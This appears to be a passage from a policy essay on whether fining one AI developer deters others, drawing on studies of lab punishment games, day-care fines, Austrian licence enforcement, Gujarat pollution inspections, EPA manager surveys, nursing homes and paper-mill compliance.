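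A careful firm corresponds to a player who was already giving four or five tokens, and the rule does little for that player. In the example above, the five-token player ends the round with $26.50, while the one-token player still has $29.50 after paying the fine. The five-token player could drop to two tokens, stay out of last place and earn $3 more. A selfish player at the top therefore has a reason to give less until the worst players catch up. This hardly mattered in the laboratory, where average giving quickly came close to the maximum. It could matter more in an industry where the worst firm takes years to improve.

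*Firing the Right Bullets* (Liu, Riyanto and Zhang, 2019) repeated the experiment with 332 participants in Singapore. Under the original rules, all four players gave all their tokens 87.5 percent of the time. When each player had 20 tokens instead of five, which makes the best choice harder to make by chance, players still gave more than 90 percent of their tokens on average.

Liu and colleagues also varied the extra penalty, the part of the fine beyond the offender's gain. Halving it didn't reduce contributions. When they removed it, contributions rose at first but then declined, although the theory predicted that everyone would still end up contributing everything. If a regulator fines a flagrant offender only what that firm saved by skipping a test, other firms might therefore improve only briefly. The fine probably needs to exceed the gain by a margin that other firms can easily see.

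The same experiment offers some evidence about bystanders. Liu and colleagues found that in the 20-token games with an extra penalty, the second-lowest contributor, who had paid no fine, tended to give more in the next round. This is general deterrence on a very small scale, but it affected the player who had narrowly escaped punishment, while a careful developer usually thinks of itself as much further from the bottom.

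Groups of four are closer to the number of leading AI developers than the thousands of households or hundreds of factories in the field studies. But in most other ways the game makes the regulator's job too easy. The computer counts every token, and nobody can challenge its fines in court. Andreoni and Gee mention research by Kristoffel Grechenig and colleagues in which adding punishment reduced contributions when players received only an unreliable signal of what the others had given. A regulator judging a developer's internal testing also has unreliable information, and will sometimes blame a firm that did good work. The players also had only one way to behave well, so they could not raise their score by neglecting something the computer didn't count, as a developer could by moving staff from testing to filings.

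### Watching an outsider cheat

The players in these games were responding to fines, but seeing someone else cheat may also change people's ideas of what is normal. Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, tested this with 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University. The students had five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles and earned 50 cents for each one they solved. In most sessions they then shredded their worksheets and paid themselves from an envelope, so they could claim any score they liked.

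In some of these sessions an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything and left with all the money. He wore either a plain T-shirt, so that he seemed to be a fellow student, or a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt, which marked him as an outsider. Nine of the 37 students who saw the seeming fellow student cheat claimed a perfect score, compared with one of the 28 who saw the outsider cheat. Students who saw the outsider also claimed to have solved fewer puzzles on average than students who saw nobody cheat. Gino and colleagues concluded that people copy a dishonest member of their own group but try to distance themselves from a dishonest outsider.

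If this is right, open misconduct by a company that the leading AI developers don't regard as a peer might make their staff a little more scrupulous. Misconduct by another leading developer would be more dangerous, because the staff might copy it. But there are several reasons not to rely on the experiment.

One is the record of two of its authors, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2023) concludes that two different people independently faked data for two studies in a 2012 paper on honesty by Gino, Ariely and three others. It reports that Gino was the only author who collected and analysed the data for one study, and that Ariely supplied the data for the other, though the three researchers don't know for certain who fabricated Ariely's data. Gino denies the allegations against her. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and a federal judge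 dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university in November 2026 (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider his ruling on one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). In September 2026 a journal retracted another of Ariely's papers, on deadlines, after the same three researchers found signs of tampering. Ariely accepts that those data can't be trusted and says he isn't sure how this happened (Retraction Watch, 2026, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*).

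These findings concern other papers, but it would be hard to clear the 2009 one. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #135* (2023), a page where its authors answer questions about the data, Ariely and Ayal both state that they never had the raw data and that the data needed to reproduce the results are not available. Ayal defends the main finding by listing three other studies as conceptual replications, which test the same idea in a different way. One is a 1990 study of littering, whose result Ayal and the 2009 paper describe in opposite ways. Another concerns who is watching the participants, not whom they watch. The closest is *Following Your Group or Your Morals* (Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall, 2021). By Ayal's account, people in that study behaved worse after seeing an insider behave immorally and better after seeing an outsider do so. Ayal lists no direct replication.

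Gino and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 92 students, in which the actor only asked aloud whether it was OK to cheat. Cheating fell, which they took as evidence that drawing attention to honesty makes people more honest. They cited a study by Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in which students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than students who had recalled books. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated that study in 25 laboratories. In their main analysis, which covered 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This line of research gives regulators little reason to expect a publicised case to work as a moral reminder.

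The evidence that people copy insiders is stronger. In a finance industry study co-written by Will Gerken of the University of Kentucky, exposure to a colleague with a record of misconduct made people 40 percent more likely to commit misconduct too, according to Marketplace's *How one shady employee can poison the workplace* (2018). Engineers move between AI developers, so bad habits could spread in the same way. This would be a reason to act early against misconduct at a leading developer, even if a smaller company's breach were easier to prove.

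Even if the 2009 result is sound, it shows the effect of seeing an offence, not a punishment, because the actor left with his money. The students also knew it was wrong to claim they had solved puzzles they hadn't. Wanting to differ from a cheat may help someone resist an obvious temptation, but it won't help an engineer who sincerely believes a worrying test result is noise.

### When a fine becomes a price

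Punishment can also weaken people's existing motives to behave well. In *A Fine is a Price* (1998, published 2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied parents who collected their children late from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which forced a teacher to stay behind. They recorded late arrivals at ten centres for four weeks. Six centres then began fining parents 10 shekels for coming more than ten minutes late, while the other four introduced no fine.

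Lateness at the six centres rose and eventually almost doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed high. According to the usual explanation, which Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) summarise in their attempt to replicate the study, parents had felt an obligation to the teachers, and the fine turned the extra care into a service they could buy.

Careful firms correspond to the parents who used to arrive on time out of consideration for the teacher, but it isn't clear that those parents were the ones who changed. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) explains that the original study had only weekly averages for each centre. Those averages can't distinguish punctual parents who started coming late from habitual latecomers who came late more often.

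The fine also applied to every late parent, which makes it more like a fixed charge for lateness than a case against one company meant as a signal to others. An AI regulator could still create such a charge by fining one company a trivial sum for answering its letters two months late. Managers at another developer, which has always answered promptly because its staff think they should, would then know what a two-month delay costs and might consider it cheap in the weeks before a launch. A published fine also brings bad press and a worse relationship with the regulator, though, and the parents in Haifa didn't have to worry about either.

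A large fine is less likely to look like a price, and so is a small one that comes with a threat of something worse. One French city started fining late parents and got the opposite result from Haifa. It involved parents in designing the scheme and told them the fine was meant to protect staff, not to raise money. The amount depended on the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude the children as a last resort. The scheme has much in common with the enforcement pyramid, but the city changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

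### Neighbours of punished households

Unlike these studies, *Enforcement Spillovers* (Rincke and Traxler, 2011) followed people who heard that an authority had punished someone else. It examined television licences in Austria, where households had to register and pay an annual fee for public broadcasting. They could watch without paying, so the authority sent inspectors to look for evaders.

Rincke and Traxler used snowfall to estimate the effect of inspections. Simply comparing places with many and few inspections would be misleading, because the authority might send inspectors wherever evasion was already growing. Snow changes how many inspections take place in an area but has no obvious effect on whether a household wants to pay its licence fee. If uninspected households register more often when the weather lets inspectors work nearby, the inspections are probably the cause.

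For every three evaders that inspectors detected, an average of one other household in the area began to comply without being visited. The effect probably spread through conversation between neighbours. This is some of the clearest evidence that enforcement against one party changes what others do.

A later experiment supports it without relying on the weather. The authority had randomly assigned different types of letter to suspected evaders, and Francesco Drago, Friederike Mengel and Christian Traxler studied how their neighbours reacted. The data covered more than 500,000 households in rural Austria, according to the Hertie School, a university in Berlin. Households that received no letter became more likely to start paying when their neighbours received one, and the effect was concentrated among close neighbours.

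The households that responded in these studies had not been paying their licence fees. Households that already paid had nothing to change, so the experiments can't show how a fully compliant firm would respond. They apply best to a careful developer that has missed something concrete, such as a required filing. News of an enforcement case elsewhere could well prompt it to file. The experiments don't show whether such news would improve a weak testing culture at a firm whose paperwork is in order, because paying a licence fee involves nothing comparable.

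The ratio of three cases to one additional complier won't carry over either, because three cases could cover most of the leading AI developers and leave hardly anyone else to start complying. Awareness should also be less of an obstacle. An Austrian household might never learn of an inspection two streets away, whereas lawyers at every large AI developer will read a published decision within days. More therefore depends on whether managers think the decision is relevant to them.

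### Extra inspections in Gujarat

The experiment closest to the AI Office's problem involved a real regulator and real firms. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The extra visits were also random, so the regulator could not direct them to the plants it already suspected. The sample was 960 plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the project, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*.

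Compliance rose only slightly, even though the chosen plants were more than twice as likely as the others both to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were around five times the limit.

The extreme polluters mattered because the regulator hardly punished anyone else. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) used records of 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator, and estimated that the costs of regulation fell largely on the extreme polluters. A typical plant could receive a citation and carry on much as before. The average inspection therefore cost a plant in the group with extra visits only about half as much as it cost a plant elsewhere.

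When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it focused on those it expected to be the dirtiest. These might receive ten inspections a year, while half of the plants received less than one. In simulations based on their model, Duflo and colleagues found that inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This is good evidence for going after the worst offenders first if the aim is to cut total pollution with few inspectors. One filthy plant can emit as much as several ordinary ones, so cleaning it up can reduce total pollution a lot even if other plants don't change their behavior.

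The case for punishing the worst offender is weaker in AI, because the firm with the worst compliance record may not be the most dangerous. A small developer that ignores every letter from the regulator might have a fairly harmless model, while one that replies promptly and politely might have a model that can break into other organisations' computers. The regulator in Gujarat ranked plants by something close to the harm they caused, which an AI regulator would not be doing if it ranked firms by how badly they answered its letters.

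The plants most like a careful developer with hidden problems are those that broke the limits moderately, although they were not necessarily trying to do well. The results for these plants are a reason for caution about Friesen's proposal to inspect some firms at random. Random visits uncovered violations, but finding them changed little because the regulator reserved serious penalties for extreme cases. The AI Office could expect a similar result if it looked closely at a cooperative developer, found a weak testing process and only noted it in a letter. The experiment changed how often inspectors came, not what the regulator did afterwards, so it doesn't show what would happen if moderate violations had serious consequences.

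Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator may gain even more from better information before it decides whom to punish, because it can't sample a laboratory's testing habits the way an inspector samples emissions from a chimney.

The comparison between chosen and random inspections shows how inspections affected pollution, but not how the manager of a fairly clean plant reacts to news that the regulator has punished a filthy one. Researchers have studied this by asking managers directly and by tracking firms, such as American paper mills, after the authorities fined a competitor.

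## What managers say they do when another firm is punished

In the early 2000s, Thornton and colleagues asked managers at American factories and treatment plants how they react when another firm is penalized. Their survey comes closer than any of the experiments to showing how a signal case affects firms that were not its target.

### Eight penalties and 233 facilities

The researchers started from 112 EPA press releases announcing completed enforcement actions and picked eight from the second half of 2000 to get a mix of industries, places and penalties. They left out businesses that operated entirely outside the law, such as midnight dumpers. For each case, they drew a random sample of facilities in the same industry and state and telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at each. Officials at 233 facilities agreed to talk, a response rate of 80 percent. About 70 percent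 of these facilities had fewer than 100 employees.

Some of the eight offenders were flagrant. The vice-president of a Denver electroplating company let zinc, cadmium and other metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings in ten years. Other failures were easier to overlook. A chemical plant in Kentucky stored fuming sulphuric acid in a tank with cast-iron pipes instead of steel ones, and nobody inspected the pipes. They corroded, about 24,000 gallons of acid solution escaped in four hours, and a thousand neighbours had to leave their homes.

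When the interviewers described the offence in a manager's own industry, only 42 percent of managers recognised it. But 89 percent could remember at least one fine against some company in the previous year or two, and 71 percent could describe a particular case. They mostly remembered dramatic cases. Of the 107 who could put a figure on the penalty, 43 percent named a fine of $1 million or more. They had a poor sense of how often companies are fined. The median manager recalled eight fines in the whole country, while the authorities in Louisiana alone fined 31 companies in a single year.

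The interviewers then asked whether hearing about a fine or prison sentence at another company in the industry had ever led the facility to take any action. About 63 percent said it had. The most common action was reviewing existing programmes (57 percent), followed by changing monitoring (35 percent), buying new equipment (32 percent) and changing employee training (27 percent).

These figures cover every case a manager had ever heard of. To estimate the response to the signal case itself, Thornton and colleagues multiplied the roughly 60 percent who had acted on some case by the roughly 40 percent who had heard of this one, which gives 24 percent. They judged that too high and settled on 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all leading AI developers would hear of a penalty under the AI Act, but that doesn't mean 60 percent of them would act on it, because the 60 percent includes firms that had acted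 on only one case out of dozens, perhaps years earlier.

The answers differed a lot between industries. Among the Kentucky chemical plants, where the signal case was the corroded pipe, 93 percent had acted on at least one penalty against another firm and 64 percent had changed their training. Among Colorado electroplaters, whose signal case was the man with the 56 warnings, 71 percent had acted and 29 percent had changed their training. The survey can't show that other firms learn more from a case about an ordinary oversight than from one about brazen defiance, because the managers were not asked about the signal case alone, the Kentucky group had only 29 facilities, and chemical plants tended to be larger, which itself made action more likely. A study designed to make that comparison would be useful.

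### Why fear explains so little

Thornton and colleagues looked for evidence of each step in the standard theory, in which news of a penalty raises managers' estimates of the risk, and the higher estimates lead them to spend more on compliance. They asked managers to imagine a plant that broke the rules as the local offender had, and to estimate the chance that the authorities would find out and fine the company. The median estimate for detection was 70 percent. Managers who knew more about enforcement generally didn't give higher estimates, although those who could describe particular cases thought a company fine more likely. Managers who gave high estimates of detection and fines were no more likely to have acted than those who gave low ones.

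But managers who could describe specific cases were more likely to have acted. The interviewers recorded whether each manager could describe none, one or two, and each additional case was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of having acted, after allowing for company size and several other factors. If half of the managers who could describe no case had acted, about 73 percent of those who could describe one would have. Larger companies had about 3.5 times the odds of having acted that smaller ones did. Managers who thought penalties might close a plant were also more likely to have acted, but that result depended on the electroplaters.

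So something other than the estimated risk seems to link remembering a case to acting on it. Thornton and colleagues think the best candidate is the reminder effect. A manager who hears about another company's corroded pipe can check her own without changing her estimate of the odds of getting caught.

They infer that the punishments reassured managers, based on how the managers talked about the offenders. When told the actual penalty in the signal case, 85 percent called it reasonable, and most of the others thought it too lenient. Many managers were openly contemptuous of the offenders, and one said of a punished company that "they didn't care".

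The inference about reassurance is the weaker of the two. People can approve of a punishment even if they would have complied without it, and nobody asked these managers whether they would have cut corners if the offender had gone unpunished. The data may also understate the role of fear. Managers estimated the risk to an imaginary violator, so one who put it at 90 percent could have worried about her own plant a great deal or not at all. A manager who became afraid in 1995, replaced the equipment and then relaxed would also appear in the data as someone who had acted without fear.

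People's reports of their own good behaviour are also often unreliable, and one reviewer of the article suspected that managers had exaggerated. Thornton and colleagues replied that most had made only the modest claim of having reviewed their programmes. That is a fair point, but a review is also easy to claim and hard to disprove. The survey didn't measure emissions or accidents before and after managers heard the news, so it can't show whether the reviews found anything.

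The survey's most important limitation for the AI Office is that it took place more than 25 years after serious enforcement of American environmental law began, when most firms had long taken enforcement for granted. Thornton and colleagues warn that publicised cases may well matter more in the early years of a regulatory programme, but their survey provides little evidence about that period.

### Head turners

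Longer interviews by the same researchers make the 63 percent look less impressive. For *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies in Washington state and Ohio. The electroplaters had a median of 32 employees, while the largest chemical company had 67,000. The interviewers first asked managers which environmental improvements they were proudest of and why they had made them. They mentioned punishment only later.

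When asked in this open way, two of the 17 electroplaters cited another company's fine or prison sentence as a reason for something they had done, and none of the chemical companies did. Electroplaters called such cases "head turners" and said they looked into them, but most very rarely changed anything as a result. These answers are consistent with the survey results, because the survey counted a review as an action.

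Managers who changed nothing gave several reasons. News often arrived second or third hand, without enough detail to act on. The punished firm might do different work or be a different size. And managers saw the people who got punished as "bad guys" who flagrantly ignored the law, unlike themselves. This complacency, which comes through in the managers' own accounts, could undo the benefit of an early case against a flagrant offender. A published decision with enough technical detail would address the first reason and perhaps some of the second, but a regulator can address the third only by choosing a different kind of target.

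One manager at a large chemical company described a more useful way to read about a case. The manager ignored the size of the penalty and checked whether their own company was complying with the regulations involved. After a decision about unanswered letters, for example, a manager who read this way would check whether their company had left any letters unanswered.

Implicit general deterrence, the settled assumption that breaking the rules will sooner or later ruin a firm, did influence the smaller firms. About 60 percent of the electroplaters thought they could only comply or close. They didn't weigh the odds of detection against the cost of treatment equipment, and several spoke as if the regulations alone had made them act. Gunningham and colleagues trace this attitude to the history of enforcement in the industry. Inspectors visited every plant at least once a year, and eight of the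 17 companies mentioned past violations, fines, jail sentences or threats of closure.

This gives the best argument for early cases in either study. A single penalty may change little at other firms, but years of penalties can lead managers to stop debating whether to comply. On this view, it would be a mistake to judge the AI Office's first cases by what competitors do the following month, because the effect takes years to build. But inspectors also visited the electroplaters every year, and a few publicised fines without regular inspection might never have the same effect.

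The interviewers also asked what would happen if enforcement stopped. Most managers expected standards at other firms to slip but thought their own would keep its treatment systems running, though minor tasks such as labelling hazardous materials might lapse and expensive new measures might never begin. One electroplater hoped he would be prudent but admitted that, before writing a cheque for $80,000 or $90,000, "you'd look at what some of the other people are doing". His answer fits Bowles's description of a contingent firm. The interviews support the reassurance effect better than the survey does, because managers connected their own future spending to what other firms got away with.

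### Large firms and their reputations

Leading AI developers are more like the large chemical companies, those with over 1,000 employees. Most of these companies told interviewers that fines and deterrence had no important effect on them. They treated legal compliance as a baseline and often went well beyond it, which is over-compliance in the strict sense. They worried mainly about publicity. Even a trivial fine could alarm customers, attract watchdog groups and turn neighbours against the plant, which might then have trouble getting permission to expand.

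If AI developers think the same way, even a modest penalty against one of them could frighten the rest, as long as it made headlines. But they would be protecting themselves against embarrassment, which improves safety only where outsiders can see the failure, as when a chemical plant's neighbours smell a leak. Outsiders can't tell when an engineer at an AI laboratory has dismissed a strange test result.

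The large chemical companies said their wake-up call was an accident, the 1984 leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed an estimated two to three thousand people. Chemical companies around the world then jointly set up a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, and several managers credited it with raising standards. Gunningham and colleagues had some trouble telling how much of this praise was just talk. Companies that opened the interview by praising Responsible Care rarely mentioned it when asked what had prompted a particular improvement.

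These interviews mostly concern pollution rather than safety culture, but Gunningham and colleagues point out in a second version of the paper that the two industries treat safety, health and the environment as closely connected, since a substance that poisons a river can also poison workers. The bigger problem is that the people interviewed were environmental managers, who have a strong incentive to describe their company as one of the good ones. Managers at a firm with a hidden failure would describe it in the same way.

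### Nursing homes under a new regulator

An Australian study provides some of the missing evidence on early enforcement. In 1987, after a series of scandals, the federal government introduced 31 standards for nursing homes, ranging from health care to residents' privacy. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1991) interviewed the directors of nursing at 410 homes after the first federal inspection under the new rules but before the government had taken formal action against any of them. AI developers were in a similar position in August 2026, with new rules, an untested regulator and no penalties to learn from.

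Braithwaite and Makkai chose nursing homes because fear of punishment ought to work well there. A typical home had about 40 employees and no middle management, so a director who was worried about sanctions could simply give orders. Each director estimated the chance that the authorities would detect serious breaches, the chance of each of five sanctions, and how bad each sanction would be. The expected cost of breaking the rules was then

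$$E = D_F\,(P_1S_1+P_2S_2+P_3S_3)+D_S\,(P_4S_4+P_5S_5).$$

*D*<sub>F</sub> and *D*<sub>S</sub> are the chances that the federal and state governments would detect the breaches. Each *P* is the chance of a sanction if the home did nothing about the breaches, and each *S* is the sanction's severity, on a scale where losing federal funding for new residents counts as 1. For example, if a director put the chance of federal detection at 0.8, the chance of then losing all federal funding at 0.4, and the severity of that loss at 5, this would add 0.8 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.6 to the total.

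The theory predicts that homes with a higher *E* comply better, but the correlation between *E* and compliance was practically zero, whether Braithwaite and Makkai used the inspectors' ratings or the directors' own. Only directors' beliefs about the chance of detection by the state government seemed to matter, and their correlation with compliance was about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1 percent of the variation between homes. The theory did no better among owners, for-profit homes, directors who thought about sanctions more, or directors who believed less in the standards. In *The Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) tested the model again with data collected over time, and it still had no general explanatory power.

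None of these directors was reacting to a rival's penalty, but the result matters here because, in the standard theory, a signal case works by raising the estimates that go into *E*. If those estimates have so little to do with how well a nursing home is run, raising them further won't achieve much. But directors of nursing are trained professionals with a strong sense of duty, and the result might not hold for managers who see the rules as an obstacle. Safety researchers at a careful AI developer are probably more like the nursing directors, though the executives who set the launch date may not be.

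### Goals that are easy to meet

Even when firms respond to enforcement, the response can be worthless. They may only tick boxes, which Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007) call "ritualism" in *Regulating Aged Care*.

Inspectors made a nursing home in a large American city write goals into its residents' care plans. One resident's goal was to smoke in his or her room only three days a week. Another resident, whose problem was "upset and demanding behavior", had the goal of controlling it twice a day. Staff had also given sleeping pills at eight in the morning instead of eight at night for three weeks, and a doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets. The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but they treated it leniently because a lawyer for another home had recently fought them so hard that they couldn't face a second fight.

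The home was itself a flagrant offender, so this is a case of specific deterrence, and one anecdote can't show how often this happens. But it does show why a regulator has to read the documents it receives. If the AI Office fined a company for having no risk assessment, every other developer would make sure it had one, but an assessment can set goals as easy to meet as the smoker's. The vague summaries of training data that some AI developers have published may be an early example of this problem.

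Conscientious staff can also end up box-ticking, just because they are short of time and afraid of the inspector. Sturmberg (2019), in *Red tape in aged care shouldn’t force staff to prioritise ticking boxes*, argues that fear of failing an inspection has led Australian nursing-home staff to turn their attention from residents to paperwork. The essay doesn't measure how much care residents lost, but it describes the shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

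Scholars of symbolic compliance add that firms help to decide what counts as compliance. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, cites Edelman's work as an example of research on how one group's understanding of compliance comes to be accepted as the legitimate one. On this account, officials, companies, auditors and others settle a law's practical meaning through their dealings with each other, and the powerful have more say. In AI, the careful developers are the obvious candidates for this influence, since they write the safety procedures that a new regulator will use to judge everybody else. An early case against a company with no procedures could then strengthen the idea that compliance means having procedures, and the leading developers' own practices would become the standard without anyone having tested whether they work.

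### When firms think a penalty is unfair

Enforcement can also make firms resentful. Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, studied how her country's competition regulator dealt with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree not to compete. In *The “Compliance” Trap*, Parker (2006) observes that a plain threat often fails to make a business care about the law, because it doesn't address whether the conduct was wrong. A skilful regulator can therefore add a moral message to the penalty.

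But the moral message depends on political support. When powerful people don't think the offence is serious, as with Australian cartels at the time, businesses feel stigmatised, think the regulator is unfair, and are likely to comply less well in the long run. Big companies may also lobby politicians to weaken the agency. Most regulators then avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly, which Parker considers ineffective. She calls this the compliance trap.

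The American managers who thought the EPA's penalties reasonable already agreed that poisoning a river is wrong. The AI Office could benefit from similar agreement if its first target had released a dangerous model without testing it. A fine for late paperwork has much less moral force, and careful developers might take it as a sign of how the regulator will treat them.

Leniency toward worse offenders can also offend careful firms. One electroplater complained to Gunningham and colleagues that his company had paid a $10,000 fine for testing new equipment late, although it had bought the equipment in order to comply, while another company had paid $1,000 for dumping its waste. A regulator that escalates case by case, as responsive regulation recommends, will produce comparisons like this unless it explains why penalties differ. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reports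 that officials who use the approach without guidance or training risk inconsistency and favouritism.

According to responsive regulation theory, a regulator who tries persuasion first will seem fair when it punishes, and so will keep the moral commitment of the firms it deals with. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tested this by asking businesses how an agency had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation. They found little sign that the agency practised tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found slight evidence that firms behaved better, but no evidence of the expected change in attitudes. They also measured a restorative style, in which the regulator tries to repair harm and relationships. This had clearer effects on attitudes but not on behaviour.

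Safety culture consists of attitudes and habits, and neither style changed both. The study covers firms that dealt with the agency themselves, so a developer that only reads about a case would presumably show less of either effect. It is also one of very few direct tests. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020), nobody yet knows whether responsive regulation works better on average than the alternatives, or under what circumstances it works best.

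## What compliance records show after a rival is fined

Managers told interviewers that they review their programmes when another company gets into trouble, but nobody checked whether those reviews reduced pollution or accidents. In a few industries, official records can be used to check. American paper mills are the best studied, because large mills must report monthly how much of certain pollutants they release into rivers.

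### A fine on one paper mill

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, matched these monthly reports from 217 mills with the fines regulators imposed. They studied two pollutants, suspended solids and waste that uses up oxygen in the water as it breaks down. Their data contained only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward call this the regulator's reputation effect, since managers who hear of a fine at a nearby mill may conclude that the regulator has become more willing to punish. This effect alone cut violations by about 64 percent in the first year and 27 percent in the second.

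Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect on any mill. Shimshack and Ward later wrote more bluntly in Resources that warning letters had no impact. This is discouraging for the AI Office, which prefers to begin with dialogue. But the data contained only 44 such orders, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, and the study didn't test informal conversations between regulators and mills.

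Because regulators don't hand out fines at random, Shimshack and Ward compared periods after a fine with other periods in the same state, rather than comparing states that fine often with states that never do. They also controlled for the season, local unemployment, paper prices and several other factors. A much cruder comparison of violation rates showed a 62 percent drop, so the result doesn't depend on the more elaborate statistics. However, something else may have changed in a state around the time of a fine, such as the election of a new governor who cared about river pollution. With 24 fines from only eight authorities, a few such coincidences could have affected the result.

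Mills might also have reacted to a fine by under-reporting their pollution. If they had, reported compliance should have been worse when an inspector was present, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign of this. Employees also risked prison if they falsified a report.

The study left out fines for paperwork and reporting errors, so the two-thirds figure applies to fines for actual pollution. If the AI Office fined a company for ignoring its letters, the fine would be the kind Shimshack and Ward excluded.

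### Mills that were already clean

Most mills were already complying, and their behaviour is the closest available test of how a careful firm reacts to a rival's fine. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, followed 251 mills in 28 states over 14 years, during which regulators imposed 39 relevant fines. On average, the mills released 38 percent of the oxygen-demanding waste and 31 percent of the solids that their permits allowed. About 1 percent of mills broke a limit in a typical month.

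In the year after a mill was fined, average discharges from other mills in the state fell by about 6 percent for oxygen-demanding waste and 8 percent for solids. In the simplest economic model, a mill discharging 38 percent of its limit would have no reason to respond to another mill's fine.

Average pollution could fall because a few dirty mills cut back a lot while the clean ones did nothing, so the average can't show which mills changed. Shimshack and Ward therefore used quantile regression, which estimates changes at a chosen percentile of pollution instead of changes in the average. The 25th percentile, for example, is the level that a quarter of mills stay below. If only dirty mills responded to fines, the 90th percentile would fall and the 25th would stay the same.

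| Point in the ranking | Oxygen-demanding waste, % of limit | Change after a fine on another mill, in points | Solids, % of limit | Change after a fine on another mill, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 16.8 | −2.6 | 13.0 | −2.2 |
| 50th percentile | 33.4 | −2.3 | 24.8 | −3.5 |
| 75th percentile | 54.5 | −3.9 | 42.8 | −5.3 |
| 90th percentile | 75.1 | −4.1 | 62.1 | −5.7 |

Discharges fell at every point in the ranking, and even the 90th percentile was well within the legal limit. They fell by a larger amount at the dirtier end but by a larger percentage at the cleaner end. For oxygen-demanding waste, the drop was roughly 16 percent at the 25th percentile and 5 percent at the 90th. Most of the total reduction came from over-compliance rather than fewer violations.

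However, the mill at a given percentile can change. The 25th percentile could fall because clean mills became cleaner, or because some middling mills improved so much that they became cleaner than the clean mills were. Many mills would have to change places for that to lower every point in the distribution at once, so the clean mills probably did reduce their pollution.

Shimshack and Ward offer two reasons why a clean mill would respond to a rival's fine. The first is that discharges are partly random. Mills treat their wastewater with living microorganisms, which are sensitive to temperature, acidity and other conditions, so a mill that is usually clean can still have a month of very high discharges. About half of the violations for oxygen-demanding waste came from mills that typically released less than half of what they were allowed. These mills had reason to keep a safety margin and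 to widen it when fines seemed more likely.

Suppose that a mill aims for a discharge level *z*. The expected fine it avoids by aiming slightly lower is

$$P \times F'(z),$$

where *P* is the chance that the regulator fines a violation, and *F*′(*z*) is how quickly the expected fine would grow with *z* if the regulator fined every violation. News of a fine elsewhere raises *P*. To take invented numbers, say that a mill aiming at 50 percent of its limit has a 2 percent chance of breaking it each month, and that aiming at 45 percent halves this to 1 percent. A fine would cost the mill $500,000 in money, legal fees and bad press. If the manager thinks the regulator fines one violation in 20, the lower target saves 0.01 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $250 a month. If a rival's fine persuades the manager that the chance is one in four, it saves $1,250. A manager who can reach the lower target for $800 a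 month would do so only after hearing the news.

If this explanation is right, mills with more erratic discharges should react more strongly to a fine on another mill. They did for oxygen-demanding waste but not for solids. The second reason is that the same treatment removes both pollutants. Solids fell most at mills at high risk of breaking the limit on oxygen-demanding waste, so the reduction in solids seems to be partly a side effect of controlling that waste.

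On this account, mills over-comply even more after a rival is fined because they want to protect themselves. The account doesn't explain why they were so far below their limits to begin with, which could still reflect their values or pressure from neighbours.

A careful AI developer might protect itself in the same way against accidental breaches that the AI Office would notice. For example, it might start preparing its incident reports a week before they are due. But if the Office can't detect a weak testing habit, the expected fine for that habit is close to zero whatever the developer does, and a higher *P* doesn't change that. So the same theory that explains why clean mills responded predicts that a rival's fine won't lead developers to fix hidden failures, except in cases of shared treatment, where work that prevents visible breaches also uncovers hidden ones.

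On a more hopeful reading, some of the drop in pollution at the mills may have come from staff paying closer attention, which is part of safety culture. In the Resources article, Shimshack and Ward point out that plants can often prevent violations through maintenance, training and employee effort, without buying new equipment. But carelessness at an AI developer may not show up anywhere for years, whereas at a mill it shows up in the discharge figures within a month.

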